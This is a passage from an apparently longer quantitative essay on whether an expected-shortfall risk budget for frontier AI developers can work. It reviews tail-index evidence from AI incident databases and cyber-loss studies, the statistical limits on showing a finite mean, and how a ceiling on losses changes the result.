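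When the tail index is 1 or less, an ES budget that a regulator enforced literally would stop all frontier AI activity. Some people may think that is the right outcome for a technology with infinite expected harm, but it would apply to every developer with any chance of causing such an incident, including developer B and one with a yearly chance of one in a billion. Delbaen says that using another coherent measure, the maximum possible loss, to set capital requirements would stop all financial and insurance activity.

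## What is known about the tail index of AI incident losses?

An expected-shortfall (ES) budget would forbid all frontier AI only if AI losses have a tail index of 1 or less. Four recent datasets on AI failures offer the most direct evidence, but none yields a tail index for losses. Researchers have studied the tails of cyber losses for longer, and many of their estimates are below 1. But most of those estimates are for stolen records or numbers of victims, and the index for dollar losses can be quite different.

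### Records of AI incidents

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection of incidents that reached the media. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses a June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents. Each incident is rated from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and environmental harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5.

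These counts look like the beginning of a tail, but the ratings only rank incidents by severity. Giudici and colleagues point out that a ranking doesn't justify treating the steps between ratings as equal. The top rating also has no upper limit, so it groups together the losses that determine a tail index. The export has fields for the number of people involved, which might be a better starting point, but the analysis doesn't use them.

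Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, report that 96 per cent of 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database between 2014 and early 2025 were negligible or minor (33 negligible, 39 minor, 3 substantial and none severe). This figure could easily mislead a regulator, because it covers only autonomous vehicles and the ratings reflect analysts' views of the impact on national security, so even the fatal crashes of a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018 do not count as severe. Abraham and colleagues warn about this.

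They also compared the database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing autonomous vehicles. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12. This is a serious problem for estimating frequency. It matters less for the tail index, which is estimated only from losses above a high threshold, so missing small incidents have little effect. The estimate does require a reasonably complete list of the large incidents, with their sizes.

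*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) measured the severity of individual errors in answers to 10,000 questions put to 21 open-weight language models. Other language models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication) in half-point steps, and three human raters scored a sample of 519 answers. Wang then used a formula from earthquake research to model the number of errors with severity m or more as proportional to 10^(−b × m). A smaller b means that a larger share of errors are severe.

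The parameter b equals the tail index only if each extra point on the scale means ten times as much harm. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B have the same error rate, but their values of b are 0.66 and 1.12. The table shows what these values would imply under three assumptions about the scale.

| Harm added by one point | Tail index, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tail index, Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 1.37 | 2.35 |
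| 10 times as much | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| 100 times as much | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The average harm from an error could be finite for both models, only one, or neither, and the scores don't indicate which. The scale stops at 4, and Wang says claims about the tail beyond it "are not available". Within the scale, a pure power law was not the best fit for any of the 21 models.

Wang also extrapolated from each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard ones. The predictions were far too low for most models, because hard questions made errors of every severity more common.

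*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a power-law exponent of about 2.53 for AI incidents. It groups 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents, and the exponent describes the number of reports per incident, so it measures attention rather than harm. The paper does not say clearly whether 2.53 is the tail index itself or a density exponent, which would make the tail index 1.53. Both imply a finite average number of reports per incident. The estimated tail may be too light even for attention, because the software looked for matches among only the 150 most similar reports on each of two measures. This may have left reports out of the largest incidents, the biggest of which has 151.

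### Stolen records

Researchers can measure the size of some cyber incidents by counting the identities lost. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) did this for 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States, in which organisations lost people's personal data. The largest, an attack on the retailer TJX, exposed more than 90 million identities.

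They fitted a Pareto tail by maximum likelihood. The estimated tail index is 1 divided by the average of the natural logarithms of the ratios of each loss above the threshold to the threshold itself. For example, with a threshold of 70,000 identities and three invented breaches of 140,000, 350,000 and 2.8 million, the ratios are 2, 5 and 40. Their logarithms average about 2, so the estimated tail index is about 0.5.

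For real breaches above about 70,000 identities, the estimated tail index was 0.7 ± 0.1. It was similar for businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions, and it stayed stable while the number of incidents rose steeply until mid-2006 and then levelled off. Maillart and Sornette conclude that the mean is infinite unless there is an upper limit on breach size that takes effect. If breaches occurred at a constant rate, the total number of stolen identities would then grow faster than time, and would typically be about 25 times as large over a period ten times as long.

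Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, returned to the question with more data. They combined two databases and examined the 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between January 2007 and April 2015. These were fewer than a tenth of all breaches but contained over 99 per cent of the stolen records. The tail became heavier over the period, as its index fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. Wheatley and colleagues had to leave out nearly 40 per cent of the incidents in the databases because their size was not recorded.

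Wheatley and colleagues also found that the tail stopped at a maximum, which had grown to roughly 200 million records by 2015. Their model has a finite mean, around 6 million records per large breach, only because of this maximum. But Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, note that a breach at Yahoo in 2013 involved nearly 3 billion accounts. That is more than ten times the estimated maximum, and the breach happened during the period Wheatley and colleagues studied. If we keep their tail index and raise the maximum to 3 billion, the average large breach grows from 6 million records to about 32 million.

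According to *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021), Edwards and colleagues described breach sizes with a lognormal distribution rather than a power law. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. A lognormal can resemble a power law over a wide range of sizes, but its tail eventually falls faster and its mean is always finite. Maillart and Sornette tested their power law against a stretched exponential and found the power law sufficient above 70,000 identities, but that test doesn't rule out a lognormal.

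### Attacks with many victims

A flaw in a widely used AI system would be less like a data breach, which usually affects one organisation, than a failure in shared software, which affects many at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied cyber incidents of this kind in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, using insurance claims from 2020 to 2024.

Henderson and colleagues had a language model read the description of each claim and decide whether it belonged to a larger event. A manual check of 300 of the linked claims found four mistakes. The final list had over 150 events with at least two victims each, connected to more than 5,000 claims. It included the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 and the attack on users of the file-transfer software MOVEit. The claims didn't give the full economic loss, partly because insurance policies have deductibles and limits,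 so they measured each event by its number of victims and gave more weight to victims from years with fewer claims.

The paper reports an exponent of 1.74, which is a density exponent, so the tail index is 0.74 and the mean is infinite. One of its equations could lead a reader to conclude that the mean is finite. It gives the relative frequency of events ten times as large as being 10^−1.74, which would make them 55 times as rare. The result printed beside it, about 0.18, is actually 10^−0.74, which makes them about 5.5 times as rare. The rest of the paper agrees with the second figure, and the abstract gives a range of 5 to 7 times, or a tail index between 0.70 and 0.85.

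A power law passed the test of fit, but other distributions might pass too. Henderson and colleagues compared it with a lognormal and with a power law whose tail eventually falls off exponentially. Both alternatives have a finite mean, and both fitted slightly better on average, though not significantly. They kept the pure power law because they wanted to explore the worst case, which is reasonable for that purpose but isn't evidence that the mean is infinite.

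They estimate that an event 100 times as large as MOVEit would happen about once in 206 years and cost around $200 billion, which they think insurers could bear. The same power law is much less reassuring about the average, because events ten times as large are only 5.5 times as rare. Each tenfold step in size therefore adds about 1.8 times as much to the expected number of victims as the step before.

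### From records and victims to dollars

None of these three estimates is for dollars, and the tail index can change with the unit. Suppose the cost of an incident is proportional to the number of victims or records raised to the power β. If the index for that count is α, the index for dollars is α/β. When β = 1, doubling the count doubles the cost, and the two indices are equal. When β = 0.5, an index of 0.7 for records becomes 1.4 for dollars, so the average cost is finite even though the average number of stolen records is not.

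For the average cost to be finite, a tenfold increase in incident size must raise the cost per incident by a smaller factor than it reduces frequency. The table gives the factor by which frequency falls under each estimate. For the breaches of 2007 and 2015, this factor is calculated without the estimated maximum.

| Incidents | Measured in | Tail index | Incidents ten times as large are rarer by a factor of |
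|---|---|---|---|
| Data breaches, 2000–2008 | identities | 0.70 | 5.0 |
| Large data breaches, 2007 | records | 0.57 | 3.7 |
| Large data breaches, 2015 | records | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| Events with several victims, 2020–2024 | weighted victims | 0.74 | 5.5 |

If a breach ten times as large cost four times as much, the average cost would be finite under the estimate for 2000–2008 and infinite under the other two estimates for breaches. Henderson and colleagues cite research in which the loss per record falls as breaches get larger, which is some reason to expect costs to grow more slowly than the number of records. Random variation in cost matters less, because two events with the same number of victims may differ tenfold in cost without changing the tail index, as long as the variation doesn't itself have a heavy tail.

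Measuring dollar losses directly would be better, and two groups have tried. Eling and colleagues used three databases. One, from the data company Advisen, lists over 111,000 cyber incidents since 2001, but only 5,789 have a known financial loss. Another contains 2,123 cyber losses of more than $100,000. The third gives only the number of records stolen. They estimated tail indices with two methods and concluded that both the mean and the variance are infinite "in most cases".

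The known losses are very uneven. For malicious incidents in the Advisen data, the median loss is $150,000 and the average is nearly $18 million. But 19 out of 20 losses are unknown, and if the chance of a loss becoming public keeps rising with its size, the recorded losses will have a heavier tail than losses overall.

Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, also used Advisen's dollar losses, keeping 3,792 events after removing incomplete records. They compared several estimators of the tail index across industries, and the results varied widely. The estimates also changed greatly when they left out some of the largest losses, which they tried because very large reported amounts may never turn into real costs. Depending on the method, the resulting insurance premium ranged from affordable to so high that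 the risk was effectively uninsurable.

In the information industry, the largest of the 668 losses is $5 billion, about 62 per cent of the total. The average loss is about $12 million with it and less than $5 million without it. An estimate of the tail index therefore means little until someone decides whether the $5 billion loss was real.

Other evidence supports a finite mean. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analyses cybercrime complaints to the French gendarmerie, a national police force, and finds that the expected loss is finite. Woods and colleagues inferred a loss distribution from insurers' prices. Eling and colleagues report that a gamma distribution, which is skewed but not heavy-tailed, fit best in that study.

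The French result may not contradict the others, because a complaint normally describes what happened to one victim. An attack on 10,000 companies would appear as thousands of separate complaints rather than one enormous loss. If the cost to each victim doesn't depend on how many others there are, then

average cost of an event = average number of victims × average cost per victim.

The mean loss per victim can be finite even when the mean number of victims per event is infinite. A regulator who fitted a distribution to individual complaints could therefore find a finite mean for a hazard whose mean loss per event is infinite. A budget that covers all the harm from a developer's systems should use losses per event, or else model the tail of the number of victims separately.

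### Why the tail might be heavy

Because there is so little direct evidence, knowing what causes the cyber tail would help in deciding whether to expect the same from AI. Maillart and Sornette trace it to the sizes of the organisations that lose data. Organisations with ten times as many employees are about a tenth as common (Zipf's law), but their largest breaches are about 20 times as large. A breach 20 times as large is therefore about a tenth as common, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.77. Because this is close to the measured 0.7, they infer that a thief who has broken in can take almost everything about as easily as a few records.

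Wheatley and colleagues measured size by stock-market value instead. They found that the frequency and severity of breaches each grow as company size to the power 0.6. If market values also follow Zipf's law, these two effects give a tail index of about 0.67. In both calculations, the heavy tail comes from the mixture of small and very large targets, so no single company needs to be capable of an unlimited loss. The tail ends at the most the largest target could lose.

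The same could happen with AI deployments. If deployments ten times as large are a tenth as common and can do ten times as much harm, the index is 1. It is lower if the worst harm grows faster than deployment size, and higher if it grows more slowly. A regulator could investigate this before any catastrophe by asking developers how many people and other systems each deployment reaches. The calculation leaves out flaws that affect all of a developer's customers at once, for which the relevant size is the developer's whole customer base.

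Another argument is that AI may make the tail heavier while reducing ordinary losses, as in Perrier's warehouse-robot example. A falling average is therefore no evidence that the tail is getting lighter.

There are hints of this pattern in the data. Eling and colleagues found no significant change in the overall severity of cyber losses, partly because small losses had become more common, but the tail index for malicious incidents fell over time. In Wang's tests, larger models tended to have a smaller b, so severe errors made up a larger share of their worst answers. The human ratings supported this, but the relationship reversed when the analysis used the same lower cutoff for every model. Wrong answers to factual questions are also very different from catastrophic losses.

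However, people react to a disaster as it unfolds. Henderson and colleagues give the example of NotPetya, malware that spread between companies in 2017. Companies that had not yet been hit switched off their computers when they heard the news. If reactions like this always stop an event before it reaches a certain size, the mean loss is finite, even if smaller events follow a power law with an index below 1.

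How well this would work for AI depends on whether anyone can switch the system off. Abraham and colleagues recount that Uber quickly suspended its autonomous driving after the fatal crash in 2018. But programmers had copied deepfake software thousands of times, and no company or regulator could recall it. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers is closer to Uber's position, while one that has published the model's weights is closer to that of the deepfake makers. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore face different loss tails.

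### From cyber losses to AI losses

The evidence applies fairly directly to AI incidents that are cyberattacks. If AI plays a part in one in twenty cyberattacks of every size, AI-related attacks are a twentieth as frequent as all cyberattacks but have the same tail index. Their index would be higher only if AI's share kept shrinking as attacks got larger. AI could also change the tail for all cyberattacks, for instance by letting one attacker reach many more victims at once. The insurance claims end in 2024 and the other records earlier, so they provide little evidence about what the AI agents of 2026 might do.

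For other hazards, the cyber studies are a much weaker guide. They do not count deaths, so a regulator whose budget limits deaths could not use their estimates. The reasoning about organisations and stolen records has no obvious counterpart for a biological weapon, whose harm depends on how a disease spreads and how governments respond. Even the dollar figures are narrower than the losses the budget would cover, because they cover only the cost to the organisation where the incident happened, including compensation and fines, and omit uncompensated harm to customers or bystanders.

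Losses from large cyber incidents could plausibly have an infinite mean, especially when measured by number of victims. The evidence is weaker for dollar losses, whose mean would be finite if the tail were lognormal or losses had an upper limit. If dollar losses from AI-related cyberattacks have a tail index below 1, a developer's total ES is infinite regardless of its other hazards. To show that total ES is finite, the regulator would need to find an index above 1 for every hazard in the budget, not just cyberattacks.

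## Can records show that the mean is finite?

If a regulator assumes that the tail of a hazard's losses follows a power law, records of past incidents can help her show that the tail index α is above 1, and so that the hazard's expected shortfall (ES) is finite. No record can show this without an assumption of that kind, and even with one she would often need more large incidents than existing records contain.

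### Sample averages

Any record of losses has a finite average and a finite ES, even if the true mean is infinite, so a regulator learns more from how the average changes as the record grows. When the tail index α is below 1, the typical average of n losses grows in proportion to n^(1/α − 1), and so does the ES calculated from them. At α = 0.74, the index that Henderson and colleagues found for victims of cyber events, recording 100 times as many losses raises the typical average about fivefold.

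Chen and Wang accept a sample average as an approximation to the true average if it settles down in large samples. This is hard to judge from a short record. At α = 0.74, doubling the record raises the typical average by only 28 per cent, and a single large incident can easily move the average by more than that.

### What no test can establish

Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that data alone cannot settle questions about a mean. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) describes their result for a test of whether the mean exceeds some value. If the test has at most a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for every distribution with a finite mean, it also has at most a 5 per cent chance of detecting a mean that does exceed the value. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) gives the corresponding result for confidence intervals. If a method always produces an interval with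 finite ends, its worst-case probability of missing the true mean is one.

Records alone cannot prove that the mean is finite, because a very rare kind of incident can change the mean without appearing in the data. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 recorded incidents from a distribution with a finite mean. A second distribution is identical except that one incident in ten million comes from a Pareto tail with α = 0.8. Its mean is infinite, but a record of 1,000 incidents has only a one in 10,000 chance of including anything from that tail. Any procedure that certified the first distribution as having a finite mean would therefore certify the second almost as often. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) makes the same point with a single event. If the event has probability τ and causes a loss of v/τ, it adds v to the mean however small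 τ is, and sampling can never prove that no such event exists.

Because losses cannot be negative, the regulator can still put a lower bound on the mean. Suppose she allows an average of $1 million per incident, and the first five incidents cost $2 million each. If the true average were within the limit, at most half of all incidents could cost $2 million or more, so the probability of five in a row would be at most 1 in 32. Zhu and Duchi prove that a more general version of this calculation is valid for any non-negative losses. The regulator can therefore use records to show that a developer has exceeded a limit on average loss, but not that it has kept within one. The same holds for an ES limit. ES is never smaller than the mean, so an upper bound on ES would also be an upper bound on the mean.

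Records cannot prove that the mean is infinite either. Chen and colleagues concede that nobody can be sure an infinite-mean model generated a real dataset. If losses could not exceed $1 quadrillion, the mean would be finite, but the records would almost certainly look the same.

Some tests address this question directly. *Measuring productivity dispersion* (2019) describes one by Trapani, which starts from the hypothesis that a chosen moment, such as the mean, is infinite and checks whether the data contradict it. This puts the burden of proof on showing that the moment is finite, as a cautious regulator would want. But the test is guaranteed to work only as a sample from one fixed distribution grows without limit. For a record of any given size, a mixture like the one above would produce the wrong result.

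### The Hill estimator

If the regulator assumes that losses above some threshold follow a Pareto tail, she has to estimate only α. The usual method is the Hill estimator, which Maillart and Sornette applied to stolen identities. She chooses how many of the largest losses, k, to treat as the tail, and uses the next largest loss as the threshold. She then divides each of the k losses by the threshold and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. The average estimates the shape parameter ξ, and its reciprocal estimates α.

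The method works because taking logarithms turns a Pareto tail into an exponential distribution. The chance that a tail loss is at least e^t times the threshold is e^(−αt), so the logarithm of the ratio of loss to threshold averages 1/α.

An exponential distribution's standard deviation equals its mean. The average of k independent logarithms therefore has a relative error of about 1/√k, and so does its reciprocal, which gives

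standard error of α ≈ α/√k.

If 50 tail events give a tail-index estimate of 1.2, the standard error is 1.2/√50, or about 0.17, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.87 to 1.53. The estimate suggests a finite mean, but the interval includes values below 1, for which the mean is infinite.

The lower end of the interval is above 1 only if k is greater than (1.96 × α/(α − 1))². The fraction α/(α − 1) is also the multiplier that converts value at risk (VaR) into ES, so a finite mean is hardest to confirm where ES is largest relative to VaR.

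| Estimate of α | Tail events needed to exclude 1 | Size of record if the tail is the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35 | 700 |
| 1.2 | 139 | 2,780 |
| 1.1 | 465 | 9,300 |
| 1.05 | 1,695 | 33,900 |
| 1.01 | 39,189 | about 784,000 |

These numbers hold only if the estimate comes out exactly as listed. If the true index were 1.1, a regulator with 465 tail events could exclude 1 only about half the time. The regulator would need roughly 900 tail events for a four-in-five chance of excluding it.

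Chen and Wang suggest using the largest 1 to 5 per cent of losses as the tail. For the 3,792 cyber losses that Peters and colleagues kept, that is 38 to 190 losses. With 190, the estimated tail index would have to be above about 1.17 for its confidence interval to exclude 1, and with 38 it would have to be above about 1.47. Cyber losses are much better documented than AI losses, for which incident databases mostly lack dollar figures.

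### Where the tail begins

The confidence interval reflects only sampling error. It takes for granted that the tail is Pareto above the chosen threshold, and the choice of threshold can decide the answer. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x million dollars is (1 + x)^(−1.2). The tail index is 1.2 and the mean is finite, but the curve approaches a pure power law only gradually. With unlimited data, the Hill estimator would give these results:

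| Threshold | Share of losses above it | Hill estimate of α |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 44% | 0.84 |
| $10 million | 5.6% | 1.14 |
| $100 million | 0.4% | 1.19 |

At the lowest threshold, more data would make the regulator increasingly confident that the mean is infinite, even though it is finite. Raising the threshold removes most of the bias but leaves fewer losses to work with.

*Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 ways to choose the threshold. Belzile and Davison point out that analysts often ignore the uncertainty this choice adds, and that the size of the Hill estimator's bias is unknown in practice. An analyst can reduce the bias by fitting the generalised Pareto distribution, which describes the curve in the example exactly. But the standard error of ξ is then (1 + ξ)/√k, compared with ξ/√k for Hill. At α = 1.1, the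 regulator would need about 1,700 tail events to exclude an infinite mean, instead of 465.

Analysts often choose the threshold by eye, plotting the Hill estimate for every k and looking for a flat stretch. Chen and Wang show a flat stretch at about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, but they also mention stock data that has none. Another common plot shows the average excess over each threshold, which should form a straight line if the generalised Pareto distribution fits. This plot fails when the mean is infinite, which is the case the regulator is worried about, because the average excess then does not exist.

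Peters and colleagues' results include an extreme example of a threshold that is too low. One set of their estimates treats each industry's smallest loss as the start of the tail. In the information industry, the smallest loss was $1 and the estimated index was 0.09. If that index were right, about 90 of the industry's 668 losses should have exceeded $5 billion, but the largest was $5 billion.

### Lognormal losses

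Lognormal losses always have a finite mean, but their Hill estimate can be well below 1. Suppose the median loss is $100,000 and the natural logarithm of losses has a standard deviation of 3. The mean loss is then about $9 million. With unlimited data, the Hill estimate would be about 0.7 when calculated from the largest 10 per cent of losses and 0.9 from the largest 2 per cent. It would reach 1.4 only when calculated from the largest one in 10,000.

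Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, recommend estimating where the power law starts and then comparing it with alternatives such as the lognormal. The comparison uses a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are under one model than under the other. Small samples often cannot distinguish a power law from the alternatives. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) applied a goodness-of-fit test to simulated lognormal data, and the test failed to reject a power law until the sample had about 300 observations. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) tested a large collection of networks for power laws in their numbers of connections and found that the lognormal fitted at least as well in 88 per cent of cases.

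For an ES budget, the distinction determines whether the quantity being limited exists. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, argues that it matters little in practice for wealth, because a lognormal with a high variance behaves much like a power law. That is fair for averages calculated from records, which are unreliable in both cases, but not for an ES budget.

### Missing losses and changing systems

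Missing records can bias the index in either direction. Suppose 5 per cent of $1 million losses become public, and the share doubles with each tenfold increase in loss, reaching 80 per cent at $10 billion. Over that range, a true index of 1.2 would look like 0.9. If the share halved with each tenfold increase instead, perhaps because companies settled their worst cases privately, a true index of 0.9 would look like 1.2. Requiring developers to report every loss above a fixed amount could remove much of this problem, but only for future incidents.

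The largest losses, whose removal changed Peters and colleagues' estimates so much, are also recorded less precisely than the others, because amounts above $1 billion are often rounded. Incidents that share a cause reduce the information further. If 50 tail losses came from ten shared failures, the regulator would have closer to ten independent observations. The interval around an estimate of 1.2 would then run from about 0.46 to 1.94.

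AI also changes quickly, so a regulator cannot just wait for data to accumulate. At ten tail events a year, she would need more than 46 years to collect 465, and by then the systems would have little in common with those at the start. Pooling old and new systems can hide a heavier tail. Suppose 99 per cent of recorded incidents come from older systems with α = 1.5 and 1 per cent from newer ones with α = 0.9, with the same smallest loss. The newer systems cause most of the losses only among those larger than about 2,100 times the smallest loss, and roughly one incident in 50,000 is that large. A record of several thousand incidents would therefore look like α = 1.5 even though the combined mean is infinite.

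### Estimating ES when the mean is finite

Suppose the regulator somehow knows that α is between 1 and 2. Sample ES then converges to the true value, but its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1 − 1/α)), more slowly than the n^(−1/2) rate for losses with a finite variance. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, prove that no method can achieve an essentially faster rate without stronger assumptions about the losses. Taleb estimates that at α ≈ 1.14, which corresponds to the "80/20" rule, estimating an average equally well takes over a billion more observations than with normally distributed data.

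The regulator could instead estimate α and multiply VaR by α/(α − 1), but when α is near 1, a small error in the estimate greatly changes the result. The table shows both problems.

| True α | Data needed to halve the error in sample ES | Rise in the multiplier if α is 0.05 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8 times as much | 7% |
| 1.2 | 64 times as much | 28% |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times as much | 91% |
| 1.05 | about 2.1 million times as much | infinite |

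The errors in sample ES are also lopsided. When α = 1.2, losses so large that only one incident in 10,000 produces them contribute 46 per cent of the 99% ES. A record of 1,000 incidents has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such loss, so its sample ES will usually be too low. If the record does contain one, its sample ES may be far too high.

*Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (Bartl and Eckstein, 2024) offers a partial remedy. The method splits the data into blocks, calculates ES in each, and combines results from the middle of the range, so that one extreme loss cannot dominate the estimate. But its guarantee requires a finite variance, which a Pareto tail has only when α is above 2.

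Standard confidence intervals can understate the uncertainty in an ES estimate. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) notes that analysts can use the delta method, which treats the formula as a straight line near the estimate, to turn the Hill estimator's standard error into a confidence interval for ES. For an α estimate of 1.2 from 50 tail events, the multiplier is 6 and the delta method gives an interval from −2.3 to 14.3. The multiplier cannot be negative, and the upper limit is also misleading because the interval for α extends below 1, where ES is infinite.

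This instability can affect decisions as well as estimates. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a case in which one of two options has a lower true ES, but adding or removing a single data point can change which one looks better. The losses in their example have a finite mean but an infinite variance. In a sample of n observations, the probability that one point can reverse the choice is at least proportional to n^(1−p)/(ln n)², where p, between 1 and 2, is the highest power of the loss with a finite average. This lower bound shrinks as data accumulate, and the result doesn't mean that every comparison of two developers is this fragile. But it shows that a ranking can be unstable even when the true ES values clearly differ.

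Estimates of ES can have large errors even without a heavy tail. *Coherent Risk from Finite Models* (Kania, 2026) considers a catastrophe that costs a fixed amount M with probability 0.5 per cent and otherwise costs nothing. ES over the worst 2.5 per cent of cases is 0.2M, because the catastrophe accounts for a fifth of those cases. With 512 independent observations, the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 0.125M. If M were $10 billion, the true ES would be $2 billion and the typical error about $1.25 billion.

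There is a 7.7 per cent chance that none of the 512 observations contains a catastrophe, in which case the estimated ES is zero. With 128 observations, the chance is 53 per cent. A better estimator cannot fully solve this. Kania's general bound implies that, for any method using 512 observations, some distribution of losses between 0 and M gives at least a 7 per cent chance of an error close to 0.1M or larger. If each observation is a year of incidents, 512 observations is far more than anyone could realistically have.

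### Expert judgement and causal models

Defenders of an ES budget can reply that regulators should look for evidence beyond incident records. Nuclear engineers assessed reactors without waiting for hundreds of meltdowns, and a regulator could likewise combine tests of AI systems, causal models of how harm spreads, and expert judgement. This reply is strong for incident frequency, since tests can reveal failures before they cause harm, but weaker for the tail index.

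*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines a method for forecasting an AI system's worst failures. The method scores how close the system comes to failure on each test input, fits a line to the highest scores, and extends the line to rarer inputs. On real user prompts marked as toxic, where the score was based on the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word, the forecasts were too low for all eleven language models tested. The method also fails when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the tests lack. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a million test prompts will probably include none, but ten billion prompts in deployment will include about a hundred.

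Schwarzer and Niekum then trained models so that their failures became easier to forecast, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. This is encouraging, but the scores measure how close a system is to failing. A regulator would still need to know how the dollar loss from a failure is distributed.

A causal model can address that, as Maillart and Sornette did when they traced the tail of data breaches to the sizes of organisations. There are many organisations, so this approach uses far more data than a list of disasters. But when the tail index is near 1, a small error in the model can still change the answer. If AI deployments follow Zipf's law and harm grows as deployment size to the power β, the tail index is 1.11 for β = 0.9, which gives a finite mean, and 0.91 for β = 1.1, which gives an infinite one. The regulator would need to know β to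 within a few per cent, for catastrophes larger than any she has observed.

She could also ask experts. Few people have intuitions about a tail index, but she could infer one from how often they expect losses above two different amounts. If an expert expects a loss of $10 billion or more once in 20 years and a loss of $100 billion or more once in 200 years, the implied index is 1. Changing the second answer to once in 300 years raises the index to 1.18, and changing it to once in 150 years lowers it to 0.88. To get the index right to within 0.1, the expert would have to judge the ratio of the two frequencies to within about 26 per cent. Even perfect answers would describe only the tail between $10 billion and $100 billion, but whether the mean is finite depends on the tail beyond that range.

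Consulting more experts doesn't necessarily help. If the regulator averages their probability distributions, the combined tail is as heavy as the heaviest one. Suppose nine experts estimate a tail index of 1.5 and one estimates 0.9. The combined mean is infinite if she gives the tenth expert any weight at all. She could use the median estimate, but she would be ignoring the possibility of an infinite mean, which the budget is supposed to guard against.

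The difficulty persists even if everyone agrees that α is above 1. Suppose the regulator considers every value between 1 and 1.5 equally likely. Each of these values gives a finite mean, but the means become so large near 1 that their average is infinite. She can avoid this by starting the range above 1, but her answer then depends on where it starts. The average loss is about 5 times the smallest loss if the range starts at 1.1, about 9 times if it starts at 1.01, and about 13 times if it starts at 1.001. Distinguishing 1.01 from 1 would take tens of thousands of tail events, so in practice she would be choosing the starting point by judgement.

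## Does a ceiling on losses rescue the budget?

No AI incident can destroy more wealth than the world has or kill more people than are alive. If a loss cannot exceed some ceiling H, its mean and its expected shortfall (ES) at every level are at most H, whatever the tail index. Defenders of an ES budget can therefore reply that an infinite mean comes only from extending a Pareto curve past the largest possible loss.

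Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, use this argument for deaths in war. They rule out an infinite mean, even though their data seemed to have one, because no series of events can kill more than the whole population. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, point out that a bank can't lose more than its entire value.

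The objection is correct, and a ceiling on losses removes some of the worst consequences of an infinite mean. An ES budget would no longer forbid all frontier AI, and a developer would get credit for preventing incidents. But the regulator then has to specify the ceiling, and when the tail index is below 1, the ES depends heavily on the value she specifies.

### How much the ceiling matters

Suppose the smallest loss from an incident is $1 billion and the tail index α is 0.74. Henderson and colleagues found that index for the number of victims of cyber events, so using it for dollars is an assumption. Any loss that would have exceeded H counts as H. The 99% value at risk (VaR) is about $504 billion for every ceiling above that amount. ES adds the average amount by which the worst 1 per cent of losses exceed VaR:

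ES(99%) = VaR + 100 × ∫ P(X > x) dx, with x running from VaR to H.

With H in billions of dollars, this comes to about 385 × H^0.26 − 1,435, where 0.26 is 1 − α. The table gives the 99% ES in billions of dollars, with two lighter tails for comparison.

| Ceiling H | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 | α = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 58 | 223 | 882 |
| $10 trillion | 63 | 326 | 2,782 |
| $100 trillion | 64 | 408 | 6,239 |
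| $1,000 trillion | 64 | 473 | 12,529 |
| None | 65 | 724 | infinite |

Raising the ceiling from $1 trillion to $1,000 trillion makes the ES 14 times as large at α = 0.74. It doubles the ES at α = 1.1, even though the mean there is finite without any ceiling. At α = 1.5, the choice of ceiling hardly matters to the regulator.

With a ceiling of $100 trillion and α = 0.74, nearly a third of the ES comes from the one incident in 5,000 that reaches the ceiling. If a regulator announces an ES of $6.2 trillion, that figure therefore depends mostly on the ceiling she chose. Past losses will not help her choose it, because 200 incidents of this kind would have only a 4 per cent chance of including one above $100 trillion. Estimating a maximum from past losses can also give a badly wrong answer, as the Yahoo breach showed for the number of records stolen.

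Developers also have a reason to lobby for a lower ceiling. If a developer that causes one such incident every year persuades the regulator to lower the ceiling from $1,000 trillion to $100 trillion, its ES falls by half. To achieve the same reduction through safety work, it would have to prevent about half of its incidents.

A defender could answer that the budget is for comparing developers, so the ranking matters more than the level of ES. This works when all developers have the same tail index. Whether the ceiling is $100 trillion or $1,000 trillion, a developer that makes its incidents ten times rarer lowers its ES by about 89 per cent.

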